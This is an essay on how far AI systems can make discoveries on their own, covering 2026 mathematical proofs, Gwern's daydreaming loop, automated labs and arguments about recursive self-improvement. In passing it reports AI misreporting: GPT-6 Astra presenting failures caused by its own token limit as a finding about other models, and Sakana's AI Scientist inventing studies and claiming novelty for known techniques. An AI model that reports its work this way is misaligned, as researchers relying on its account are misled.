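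These runs refute the strong form of the claim, that a model can't reason far on a set problem without hints. The model had its training, a problem and a general instruction to solve it, and it fully solved about 230 of the problems. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the agent could search the web or run programs while it worked, so this may not have been a closed loop in the strict sense. If it could, it may have found a useful paper or tested a conjecture on small cases, but nobody outside the system would have told it which paper to read or what to test.

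The results suggest that a trained model can make a lot of progress before it needs another correction. But the October model had presumably also been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, so the results aren't evidence that a model could have reached this level by practicing alone.

People also supplied every question. The 4,000 problems came from those mathematicians had collected over generations by noticing patterns and deciding which were worth a conjecture. Each run ended with an answer to one of these problems or with no answer, and the model didn't have to decide what to work on next.

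Proofs also reveal little about subjects in which reasoning can't settle the answer. According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying and failing to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is at least 20 times the estimate for a typical October proof. More computing might eventually produce a consistent theory, but physicists would still need experiments to test whether it describes this universe.

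## Choosing questions and building on earlier insights

Besides solving problems, a researcher has to decide which ones are worth working on and remember enough of the earlier work to build on it. OpenAI's October runs tested neither ability, because they were separate attempts at known problems.

In 2025 people were still debating whether a language model had ever produced a useful insight that was absent from its training data. The examples were modest. In one, Google DeepMind's FunSearch had a language model write millions of programs, a few of which constructed a record-sized set of points for a problem in combinatorics. Sceptics responded to anecdotes from other fields by arguing that models make many suggestions and people repeat only the ones that work.

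The 2026 proofs settled that point. They include results mathematicians had wanted for decades, and OpenAI disclosed that its model had tried about 4,000 problems in October, so nobody can dismiss the successes as a few lucky guesses among an unknown number of attempts.

They also bear on a puzzle Goedecke raised in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*. He saw no structural reason why models couldn't have new ideas, and wondered if they lacked the chance to run experiments. Mathematics seemed to count against this explanation, since it needs no laboratory and models had still done nothing interesting in it. Now that they have, a lack of experiments is a more plausible explanation for slower progress in other fields. Goedecke also suggested that nobody had built the right software around the model. Such software turned out to matter little when the model was given a problem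 to solve, since nearly all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt.

### Does progress add up?

A sceptic in the 2025 debate attributed to an optimist the argument that if a model can make some progress, ε, on a hard subject, perhaps it can repeat the step *N* times and make *N*ε progress, which has no limit. The sceptic objected that conceptual insight doesn't generally work that way.

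The argument also requires that the model keep what it has learned and that each step be about as large as the last. If each step is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds 2ε. Errors can also compound. If each step is right 95% of the time and depends on all the earlier ones, a chain of 50 steps is sound only 8% of the time, unless something catches the mistakes.

Reasoning from true premises may still not reach the result people want. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. For centuries, mathematicians proved it for one exponent or one group of exponents at a time, and by 1993 they had used computers to cover every exponent up to four million. Each result was correct, but infinitely many exponents remained. Andrew Wiles completed a general proof in 1994 using elliptic curves, which had no known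 connection to the problem for most of its history.

The example favors the sceptic, but the optimist made a different argument. A model trained on open mathematical problems, with a proof checker to mark its attempts, would fail at most of them until it learned to try simpler cases and related problems. Some of its answers to these would be new results, so it would have learned to pose interesting problems because doing so helps it solve hard ones. Fermat's theorem also offers some support for this argument. Around 1850, Ernst Kummer proved it for a large class of exponents with his new theory of "ideal numbers", which grew into a central part of number theory.

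The sceptic answered that an ability can be useful without training ever producing it. Telepathy would be useful in social life, but people didn't evolve it. There has to be a path to the ability as well as a reward for having it. In the imagined training, a useful detour is rewarded only if the model happens to take it and then solves the original problem. If every attempt fails, the reward doesn't distinguish good detours from useless ones.

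Something like the optimist's prediction has since happened. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed on that attempt but proved something new about the zeros of the zeta function. OpenAI's October proof about polynomial equations and fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. This would be especially good evidence for the prediction if the model proved those two results because it needed them, but they may have been separate problems on OpenAI's list.

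In 2025 both sides agreed that the hard part was asking the right question. The October results refute the sceptic's other view, that models could solve difficult new problems only if the user supplied a nearly complete solution.

### Gwern's daydreaming loop

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025) suggested two reasons why models had not produced a breakthrough. The first is that models lack continual learning. Their weights are frozen, so they resemble people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories. Gwern knows of nobody with that condition who has produced a major new idea.

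Language models also lack continual thinking. A model runs only when someone gives it a task, whereas people's minds keep working in the background, and they may have an idea about something they haven't considered for years. Gwern, for example, got the idea for the essay while writing about video games.

Neither gap prevented the breakthroughs of 2026, when models that presumably had fixed weights solved open problems on request. A long context gives a model enough memory to finish one argument. Gwern's diagnosis fits better when the work takes many sessions and nobody has said what to look for.

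To fill the second gap, he proposes a loop that runs in the background:

1. A program draws two ideas at random from a store of facts or documents.
2. A model looks for a connection that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a shared problem or a contradiction.
3. A model acting as critic scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, so that later draws can use them.

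The loop draws only two ideas at a time, but it can still combine three, because a pair that survives becomes a single idea that can combine with a third. It would miss a set of three only if no two of them were interesting together.

The loop relies on new ideas leading to more new ideas, like Turing's chain reaction. Suppose the store holds *n* ideas and a random pair has probability *p* of producing something worthwhile. Each new idea can pair with all *n* existing ones, so on average it leads to *pn* further ideas, which is the *r* in Turing's problem.

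With 10,000 ideas and a success rate of one in a million, *r* is 0.01. The store's roughly 50 million pairs would yield about 50 finds, which would lead to only half of another find on average. With a million ideas, *r* reaches 1 and the process could continue without limit, provided *p* doesn't fall as the store fills with variations on old ideas. But the process would have to examine half a trillion pairs. Gwern is optimistic that ideas won't run out. He cites a simple model by the economist Charles I. Jones in which recombination produces steady or even explosive innovation, even though people take the easiest finds first.

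The critic may be a bigger problem. Suppose it accepts every good idea and wrongly accepts one bad idea in 1,000. If one idea in a million is good, the critic would add about 1,000 bad ideas to the store for every good one, and later rounds would build on them. Gwern calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asks whether an outside reviewer should check results before the program saves them.

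In its basic form, the loop uses only the training corpus and a starting prompt, which includes the initial store and the instructions for the two roles. The loop is closed if the store is fixed and the critic is a model. Adding new papers to the store would give the loop hints from other people, and sending whatever passes the critic to a proof checker or a laboratory would give it an outside check.

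Gwern guesses, by analogy with the human brain, that the background search would cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, and that a good solution might cost about 100 times as much per task. He calls this extra cost the "daydreaming tax" and expects few users to pay it, but companies might pay it to produce training data for cheaper models.

OpenAI's ten August solutions, by contrast, cost about $2,000 in tokens, not counting failed attempts. Working on a known open problem costs much less than searching through random pairs of ideas, because mathematicians have already established that an answer would matter.

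### Attempts to build such a loop

Building the loop is easy, and several people have built similar ones. In *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, zby tested whether models that predate Gwern's essay could reinvent its main idea from a set of supplied concepts. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote essays describing the mechanism. But whoever supplied the concepts knew the answer, so the models skipped the search through useless combinations that makes the real loop compute-intensive.

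*Daydream // Residue* (2026) follows Gwern's design more closely. A scheduled program samples saved articles, notes, feeds and its own earlier output, and looks for the same mechanism under different names in unrelated fields. Most runs produce nothing. The site published 18 short pieces over ten days in May, with titles such as "Address Is Not Identity". They are reflections that a proof checker or an experiment could not confirm.

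In *ReMIND* (2026), one module generates wild text at a high temperature, another judges it, and a third turns the best of it into a coherent idea. The process starts from a user's prompt, so the system doesn't choose its own subject.

In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) ran a more controlled test of one part of daydreaming, the arrival of an unrelated subject. He gave base models, which have only been through the first stage of training, a single sentence such as "The town had two clocks, and nobody remembered which one had been right first." The models then continued the text for 4,500 tokens without a task. In some runs, the program inserted the start of a new subject every few hundred tokens, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,".

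Claude Opus 5 scored short passages from 0 to 10 for surprise, coherence and connection. Connection means that a passage sensibly joins distant parts of the text or links an old part with something new. The table shows averages over ten opening sentences for a model with 30 billion weights.

| Condition | Surprise | Connection | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
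| Penalty for repeating words | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
| Penalty, and a new subject every 150 tokens | 3.02 | 3.68 | 6.12 |
| Penalty, and a new subject every 300 tokens with the earlier text removed | 3.75 | 3.30 | 6.87 |

New subjects helped, but less than the table suggests. The program rotated through four phrases, and when a phrase came up again, the model often repeated what it had written the last time. When the phrases were 150 to 300 tokens apart, 65–80% of the scored passages were mostly copies. The judge was given only the previous 600 tokens, so it often scored these copies as clever returns to an earlier theme. With the copies left out, new subjects every 150 tokens raised surprise by 1.19 points instead of 1.42, and connection by 0.71 instead of 2.37.

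The last row of the table is the most relevant to building on earlier insights. In those runs, the model could see only the opening sentence and the newly inserted phrase, and its passages scored at least as well as when it could see everything it had written. It got no measurable benefit from its earlier text. Carrying selected memories across the interruptions didn't help either. The interrupted texts read as if they started over each time, and none of the methods produced a document that developed as a whole.

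Ono Filho also tried interrupting the models with new subjects on a task whose results could be checked externally. The models wrote rules for packing items into as few containers as possible when the items arrive one at a time. Interrupted models produced three to four times as many valid and distinct rules as uninterrupted ones, but their best rule was no better.

These models were small and had no goal for most of the experiment. Nobody asked them to look for a connection, as Gwern's loop would ask a model to do. A stronger model might do better. But none of these projects has shown the compounding that Gwern's proposal depends on, in which later finds build on earlier ones and the supply of good ideas grows.

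### Learning within a session and between sessions

To keep a line of inquiry going, a researcher has to favor discoveries that make others possible. The computer game Little Alchemy 2 is a simple test of this, since players combine elements to make new ones, which they can then combine again. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) found that most models of the time discovered fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's o1 was an exception. People balanced trying uncertain combinations with "empowerment", a preference for elements that would open up more combinations later. The weaker models mostly tried uncertain combinations.

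The team also found that, inside the models, uncertainty and the choice itself appeared in earlier layers of the network than empowerment did, so the models seemed to choose a move before processing its future value. DeepSeek's reasoning model went over combinations and past trials at greater length, which looked more like human exploration.

This weakness has since shrunk considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring and solving unfamiliar environments. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model had become better at exploring and more efficient at learning how to explore.

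Learning from one attempt to the next is a different ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a benchmark in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and have the chance to learn from their mistakes. As of July, Epoch had seen little evidence that they did. Astra came out later, so this may have changed, but a high score on unfamiliar puzzles doesn't show that a model will get better at a game by playing it repeatedly.

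The usual substitute for continual learning is to have the model write notes and read them at the start of the next session. Notes can preserve a conclusion or a list of failed approaches, but when writing them the model has to know what will matter later. Training on past work could retain more, but it risks reinforcing the mistakes in that work. A model that edits its own weights, like the one in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removes the strict form of Gwern's first gap, but it learns from graded answers, and a long research project may have nobody to grade the steps.

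Shared publications do for a group some of what memory does for one person. For example, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November drew on the partial result that OpenAI had published in October. The insight passed from one system to the next through the literature, and a person decided to pursue it.

### Choosing what matters

Epoch AI has tested this kind of judgment on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects. Its staff grade the results by the standard they expect of an employee. In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong, Burnham and Bye don't take this to mean that the work is 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and a person would still have to find and fix the rest.

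The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It observed these failures correctly but presented them as a key finding about the models' abilities, when they resulted from the token limit it had set.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, published in November, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for any loop in which a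 model chooses what to keep.

A team from Princeton and other institutions gave agents more freedom, asking them to answer the research questions from two AI papers. The papers were unpublished, which kept the answers out of the training data. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000, web access and graphics processors. The original authors then reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

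According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Their automated reviews identified many of the problems the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their budget unspent.

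Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Opus 4.8 is also no longer the best model. Still, the agents clearly had enough input, since they could read the literature, run experiments and get criticism. They stalled because they made poor use of it.

Anthropic reports similar weaknesses in its own models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and says it overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. That judgment comes from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult biology problems. According to a summary in the newsletter *moving faster than policy*, Anthropic considered Claude still weak in mid-2026 at choosing which engineering and research problems to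 work on, but its data showed the gap narrowing.

### Problems that models set themselves

A model can easily pose a hard problem by multiplying two large secret primes and asking for the factors, as the RSA challenge did. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* (2026) proposes judging an AI by the exam it sets, and excludes this trick by requiring the AI to solve its own exam without an answer key. This rule makes the task fairer, but it doesn't exclude pointless problems.

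In mathematics, people and AI systems already share the work of posing problems. For example, experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions, led Terence Tao to split a bound he wanted to prove into two conjectures. ChatGPT proved one and Tao proved the other. AlphaEvolve supplied evidence about which statements might be true, and Tao decided which would be useful.

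Choosing a problem is easier when a clear goal limits what counts as a good choice. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes how he told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take at most 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives about local parks and water projects before those projects go out to bid. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

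Mollick supplied the goal, but the model chose the question (which projects were coming up) and found its own sources. A scientist's goal, such as understanding aging, gives much less guidance about what to do next. Even the business idea is a guess until sales representatives decide whether to pay for it, and the model can't work out from the agendas what they will decide.

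## Discovery that needs experiments

A model cannot work out by reasoning alone whether sales representatives want a newsletter, and most questions in empirical science are similar. Someone has to grow the cells, mix the chemicals or find the document. It is less clear whether a model that can get measurements also needs people's ideas.

### Autonomy and isolation

Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomy (no human help) from isolation (no outside input). The models in Kong and colleagues' long conversations were both autonomous and isolated. A weather station that makes forecasts from its own instruments is autonomous but not isolated, since it gets new readings all day. Laboratory scientists call a system "closed-loop" when the results of one experiment determine the next, although such a system takes input from the world and so isn't closed in the strict sense.

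Human help also varies in kind. A technician who carries a tray between two machines contributes labor but no ideas. A safety officer who approves or rejects a finished plan contributes at most one bit of information per plan, and hardly any of it is about the science. A chemist who explains why a reaction failed contributes an idea, and this kind of help matters most in judging whether AI can do science by itself.

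Autonomous experiments are older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Adam, a robot that Ross King and colleagues built in the 2000s to work out what yeast genes do. Adam stored background knowledge and rival hypotheses in a logical language, chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. *"Turing Tests" for an AI Scientist* (2024) reports that Adam prioritized experiments likely to refute many hypotheses at once and needed fewer experiments than a method that chose them by cost.

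Suppose that one of 1,000 genes is responsible for a trait, and all are equally likely. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment can rule out half of the remaining genes, ten experiments are enough. Both methods depend on experimental results, but a system that reasons well about which experiments to run needs far fewer of them.

### The Chalmers yeast system

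King is also the senior author of a newer system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe how it works:

1. A program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and found 735 logical rules. The facts came from public databases that biologists had compiled, and the team chose which kinds of fact to include.
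2. A statistical program linked the rules to existing measurements of amino acids in thousands of yeast strains, each missing one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, such as that cells with less arginine resist caffeine better.
3. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, wrote several plans for testing a hypothesis, picked the best and translated it into instructions for the machines. The team supplied the protocols and laboratory limits in the prompt, and a person checked the final plan for safety.
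4. Robots mixed the ingredients, grew the yeast for 20 hours and measured its growth and chemical content. People prepared stock solutions, sometimes moved plates and copied files between computers that weren't connected.
5. Software analyzed the results and stored them, including the failures.

Of the seven hypotheses in the first set of experiments, two correctly predicted how an added amino acid would change the yeast's resistance. Three predicted the wrong direction, and in the other two the amino acid had little effect. Two correct predictions out of five clear effects is no better than chance, though five is too few to judge by.

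The experiments were still informative. Adding arginine to yeast treated with caffeine slowed the yeast's growth by 19% per millimolar (a unit of concentration) beyond what the two substances did separately, an interaction nobody had described before. In another experiment, the system used the amino acid alanine as a control because its statistics showed no link between alanine and the hypothesis. But alanine almost canceled the harm formic acid did to the yeast, a much larger effect than that of the amino acid being tested.

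The system also used one unexpected result to form its next hypothesis. After the formic acid experiment, a program looked for substances inside the cells whose levels correlated with better growth. The system then tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked substance that the laboratory had in stock, and growth under formic acid rose by about 7% per millimolar. Brunnsåker and colleagues say they are the first to show this protective effect. They caution that aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, which may distort the measurement of their combined effect.

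The system generated 1,933 hypotheses but tested fewer than ten. Each test takes 20 hours of growth, so testing them all one after another would take more than four years. But the hypotheses all had the same simple form, in which a change in one substance alters the yeast's resistance to some stress. GPT-4o had trouble with hypotheses that combined several conditions.

Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the only intellectual input people need to provide is defining the system's scope and limits. That definition covers a lot, including the organism, the vocabulary and the form of every hypothesis. King told The Brighter Side of News, in *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, that people remain essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the broader meaning of results. The project is also weak evidence about language models, since the hypotheses came from the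 logic and statistics programs.

### A new reaction in 31 days

A chemistry project in autumn 2026 gave a language model more choice over what to research. Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one combined Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's AI platform, which controls a robotic laboratory. They asked the combined system to find its own research idea. The table is based on *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

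| Date | What the system did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2 | Within three days, proposed a reaction and wrote a detailed plan | Instructions to look for valuable new reagents and to do everything in one vessel |
| October 12 | Planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes | Changes to the plan |
| From October 14 | Ran the experiments and analyzed the data | Tests on the products, which revealed why nearly all the experiments had failed |
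| By November 1 | Planned and ran 96 more experiments, then seven in a single vessel | Some confirming experiments, and instructions to replace a bad ingredient and adjust other conditions |

The idea was to join two common types of molecule and then remove the nitrogen atom between them, leaving a direct bond between carbon atoms. Many drugs contain structures of this kind. In the first round, the nitrogen stayed in place. UA.News reports in *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* that two ingredients present in nearly all 384 experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment that left out this combination worked. In the next round 37 of 96 experiments succeeded, and in the last round six of seven did.

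So the chemists supplied an important idea as well as labor. The failed experiments showed that something was wrong but not what, and the chemists identified the problem by taking and interpreting further measurements. The system might have identified it alone, since its own data included a success without the bad combination. Molecule.one could test this by giving the system the first-round results without the chemists' explanation and letting it plan the second round. If it replaced the right ingredient, that would show the chemists' help had saved time but wasn't necessary.

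Inc. Russia reports that the project produced 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. That is weak evidence that the compounds are new, because a chemist may have made a compound that isn't in either catalogue. A new reaction can be valuable even if all its products are known. The reaction uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialized alternative. The AI did less well with the literature and misread some of the papers it cited.

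In an earlier project in the same laboratory, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed both the topic and the hypothesis. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes how the model suggested that a mild oxidant would improve a reaction used in making drugs. Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, and GPT-5.4 proposed the second round after analyzing the first. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. People wrote the prompts, made minor corrections to the procedures and approved the experiments. They then repeated representative reactions by hand and got higher yields for 11 of 14 pairs of ingredients.

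Sometimes a model can propose an answer, but a person has to collect the evidence to confirm it. Mark Humphries, a Canadian historian, asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an anonymous album of sketches from a journey in 1808. After 22 minutes it named a French aristocrat, the Vicomte de Chabot, partly because of a footnote in a 2014 thesis, Inc. Russia reports. Humphries then ordered the archival documents and confirmed the answer with a diary entry in which de Chabot describes making one of the drawings.

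### The AI Scientist

In machine-learning research, most experiments are computer programs, so an AI system can run them without a laboratory. The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is designed to automate nearly the whole research process. ČT24 (2026), the Czech public broadcaster's news service, reports that the system lists possible research directions and discards those it finds in the literature. It then writes the code, from a template people supply or from scratch, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it.

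The system's developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the developers later withdrew it. The system ran the experiments without help, but people chose the workshop and picked the three papers from a larger set. Workshops are also easier to get into than the main conference.

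A good review score shows that a paper looks sound and interesting to a few readers, which is weaker evidence of a discovery than a working chemical reaction. ČT24 notes that the system invents studies that don't exist and repeats numbers where they don't belong. In 2025 Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart independently evaluated an earlier version and found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors, and that it described well-known techniques as new. Better models have probably reduced the coding errors, but the false claims of novelty are harder to fix because running the program doesn't expose them.

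The result of training a small network follows from the code, the data and the random draws, so a system with enough computing power can produce it without any contact with the outside world. In that respect, the AI Scientist's work is closer to mathematics than to biology. But data about people, languages or cells has to be collected from the outside world, and the AI Scientist depends on data that others have already collected.

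### Whether AI can replace a theory

All three systems worked within established sciences. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that AI will keep improving predictions within existing theories but, as developers build it now, won't replace those theories. The argument has four steps:

1. A scientific revolution replaces a complicated set of ideas with simpler principles, whose consequences reach far beyond the facts that prompted them.
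2. Developers train most AI systems to reduce prediction errors on data whose categories people have fixed in advance.
3. A system trained in this way can't leave those categories.
4. So larger systems of the same kind will predict better without producing new theories.

The main example is James Clerk Maxwell, who united the laws of electricity and magnetism in the nineteenth century. His theory implied that electromagnetic waves can travel through space, including low-frequency waves that nobody had detected. These waves led to radio. Asimov Press says that a system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly but would never have found radio.

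Prediction error alone initially gave no reason to prefer Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity to Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory. Experimenters had failed to detect the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Lorentz explained this by proposing that objects shrink as they move through the ether, while Einstein dropped the ether altogether. Both theories explained the data known at the time about equally well, but Einstein's turned out to be far more fruitful.

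The second step is truer of a program that predicts protein shapes or disease rates than of a language model. A language model also starts by learning to predict, but it predicts text, including arguments about which theory is better and why. Someone can then ask it for a theory instead of a forecast. The Unique Games proof is evidence that, at least in mathematics, training on existing text doesn't rule out new constructions.

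Developers can also reward simplicity directly. One way is to choose the theory that gives the shortest total description:

total length = L(theory) + L(data | theory)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the theory, and the second is the number needed to record the data for someone who already knows the theory. Suppose 20 separate laws take 100 bits each, while four general equations take 150 bits each, and both leave 10,000 bits of data to record. The totals are 12,000 and 10,600 bits, so the general equations are preferable even though they predict no better. Likewise, if Lorentz's and Einstein's theories explain the data equally well, the one with one fewer assumption is preferable.

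This reply has a weakness, because the length of a theory depends on the language it is written in. Maxwell's 1865 paper had twenty equations. About twenty years later, Oliver Heaviside rewrote them in a new notation as the four that physicists now use. A program that compared theories in the notation of 1865 would have given Maxwell's much less of an advantage, and inventing a better notation is part of what a revolution requires.

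Maxwell's history also helps the other side. In his theory, electromagnetic waves travel at a speed of

*v* = 1/√(ε₀μ₀)

where ε₀ and μ₀ are constants that describe electricity and magnetism in empty space. Modern values give about 300,000 kilometers per second. In 1862 Maxwell got a similar figure from an electrical measurement that others had published, saw that it was within 2% of the known speed of light, and concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. He needed no new experiment for this. Heinrich Hertz did need one to produce and detect radio waves in the late 1880s. A model with the literature of 1860 would have had the evidence for Maxwell's step, but not for Hertz's.

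Asimov Press also uses the case of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London. He found more deaths in low-lying districts and blamed bad air, when the real cause was contaminated water from the Thames. An AI trained only on his records might have found subtler patterns of the same kind. But part of the problem was missing data. The physician John Snow compared households supplied by different water companies and found far more deaths among customers of the company with the dirtier water. A system that can choose what to measure could make the same comparison, provided it identifies water as a possible cause.

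The Chalmers system could not have done so, because all its hypotheses used categories that people had set. The argument applies well to such systems. Language models don't have this limit built in, but that doesn't mean they can produce a new theory. Robin and Google's Co-Scientist are AI systems that propose medical hypotheses. In a commentary reported by Clinical Laboratory International, Elemento finds that the hypotheses that held up in the laboratory mostly recombine facts already in the literature. Most human research does too, and nobody had asked these systems to overturn a theory, so their record is weak evidence either way.

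### Testing a model on the past

Training a model only on older texts, as in the benzene test, could also show whether it can reach a new theory. *"Turing Tests" for an AI Scientist* proposes a related test, in which an AI has to make some of history's most important discoveries without reading anything that reveals them. One task is to derive Maxwell's equations from simulations. The paper compares rediscovery to beating an amateur at Go and new discovery to beating the world champion, so it treats passing the test as a starting point.

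For special relativity, experimenters could cut off a model's training data at the end of May 1905, a month before Einstein submitted his paper, and give the model the published results on the ether. They would have to define success beforehand. Writing down the right formulas would not be enough, because Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already published much of the mathematics. The model would have to give up absolute time or derive a consequence that no one had yet published, such as the equivalence of mass and energy.

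If a model proposes 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picks out the right one, the physicist has supplied up to log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, of the answer. A fair test would make the model choose its own best theory. The prompt could also give too much away, since a request for a theory without an ether contains half of Einstein's idea. Even a question about why the experiments failed to find the ether reveals which of the many puzzles of 1905 was worth working on.

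A success would refute the claim that training on existing texts confines a model to existing theories. A failure would be less conclusive because, as with benzene, old text is scarce. The experimenters could reduce this problem by also testing the model on ordinary physics problems of the period. If the model solved those well but never questioned the ether, that would support Asimov Press' argument.

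Mishra and colleagues ran a milder version of such a test using ICLR 2026 papers, but they gave their models a written statement of each problem, so the models didn't have to notice that the problem existed. The comparison also covered months of ordinary progress in one field, not a change of theory.

Researchers can avoid the need for scarce old text by testing whether today's models can predict the results of future experiments. A model could study an unexplained result in physics or biology, commit to one new theory, and state what the theory predicts for an experiment that nobody has done. Neither the training data nor the prompt could then contain the answer. Someone would still have to run the experiment, which takes years in some fields.

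## AI systems that improve AI systems

An AI system that does AI research can use its results to become better at research. Some people therefore expect a chain reaction in which each improvement helps produce the next.

### Good's argument and the returns it needs

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In a 2025 survey described in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to one.

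The argument requires each round of self-improvement to leave the machine better able to make the next improvement, as Riley Harris explains in a summary of David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*. A chess program that learns better openings improves at chess but not at writing chess programs. Thorstad also asks anyone who predicts accelerating growth to specify which quantity will grow. A test score can't exceed 100%, but the amount of research a system does per day has no such limit.

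Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before. This is the series behind Turing's chain reaction, with gains in place of ideas. Unless *r* is exactly 1, the total gain after *n* rounds is

10 × (1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

| Rounds | Total gain if *r* = 0.8 | Total gain if *r* = 1 | Total gain if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
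| 3 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 260 |
| 20 | 49 | 200 | 1,867 |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | about 455,000 |

With *r* = 0.8, the total never exceeds 50. With *r* = 1, it grows steadily without limit, and it explodes only when *r* is above 1. The three cases look much alike after three rounds, so a few successful improvements are little evidence of an explosion.

A better system finds improvements more easily, which raises *r*, but the easiest improvements are usually found first, which lowers it. If each round makes the system 20% better at finding improvements while the remaining improvements are 30% smaller, then *r* is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the total never exceeds 62.5.

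The history of computer chips shows how strong the second effect can be. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that sustaining the doubling of chip density took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the industry hired more researchers. AI systems might do the extra research, but each further step would need more of it.

*r* can also change over time. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a factory owner who hires engineers to make the factory more efficient, then spends the extra profit on more engineers, who improve it further. Many real companies have run this loop for decades without explosive growth. The essay predicts that AI progress will speed up at times, but that the feedback could easily fade.

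The mathematician John von Neumann thought that machines which build other machines must have a critical size. Below it, each machine can only build something simpler than itself, and above it the process can become explosive. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose that the threshold for language models is introspection, the ability to form and use a sufficiently complete description of their own workings. They find no evidence that current models can do this. Introspection may matter less than they suggest, since engineers design better models every year without a complete description of their own brains.

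### AlphaEvolve

Most working systems improve programs by trial and error. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known example:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a language model's prompt.
3. The model proposes changes to the code.
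4. AlphaEvolve runs the changed program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into a store, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

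AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and one of its results made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Chen and colleagues call the use of AlphaEvolve's discoveries in Google's own systems the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development.

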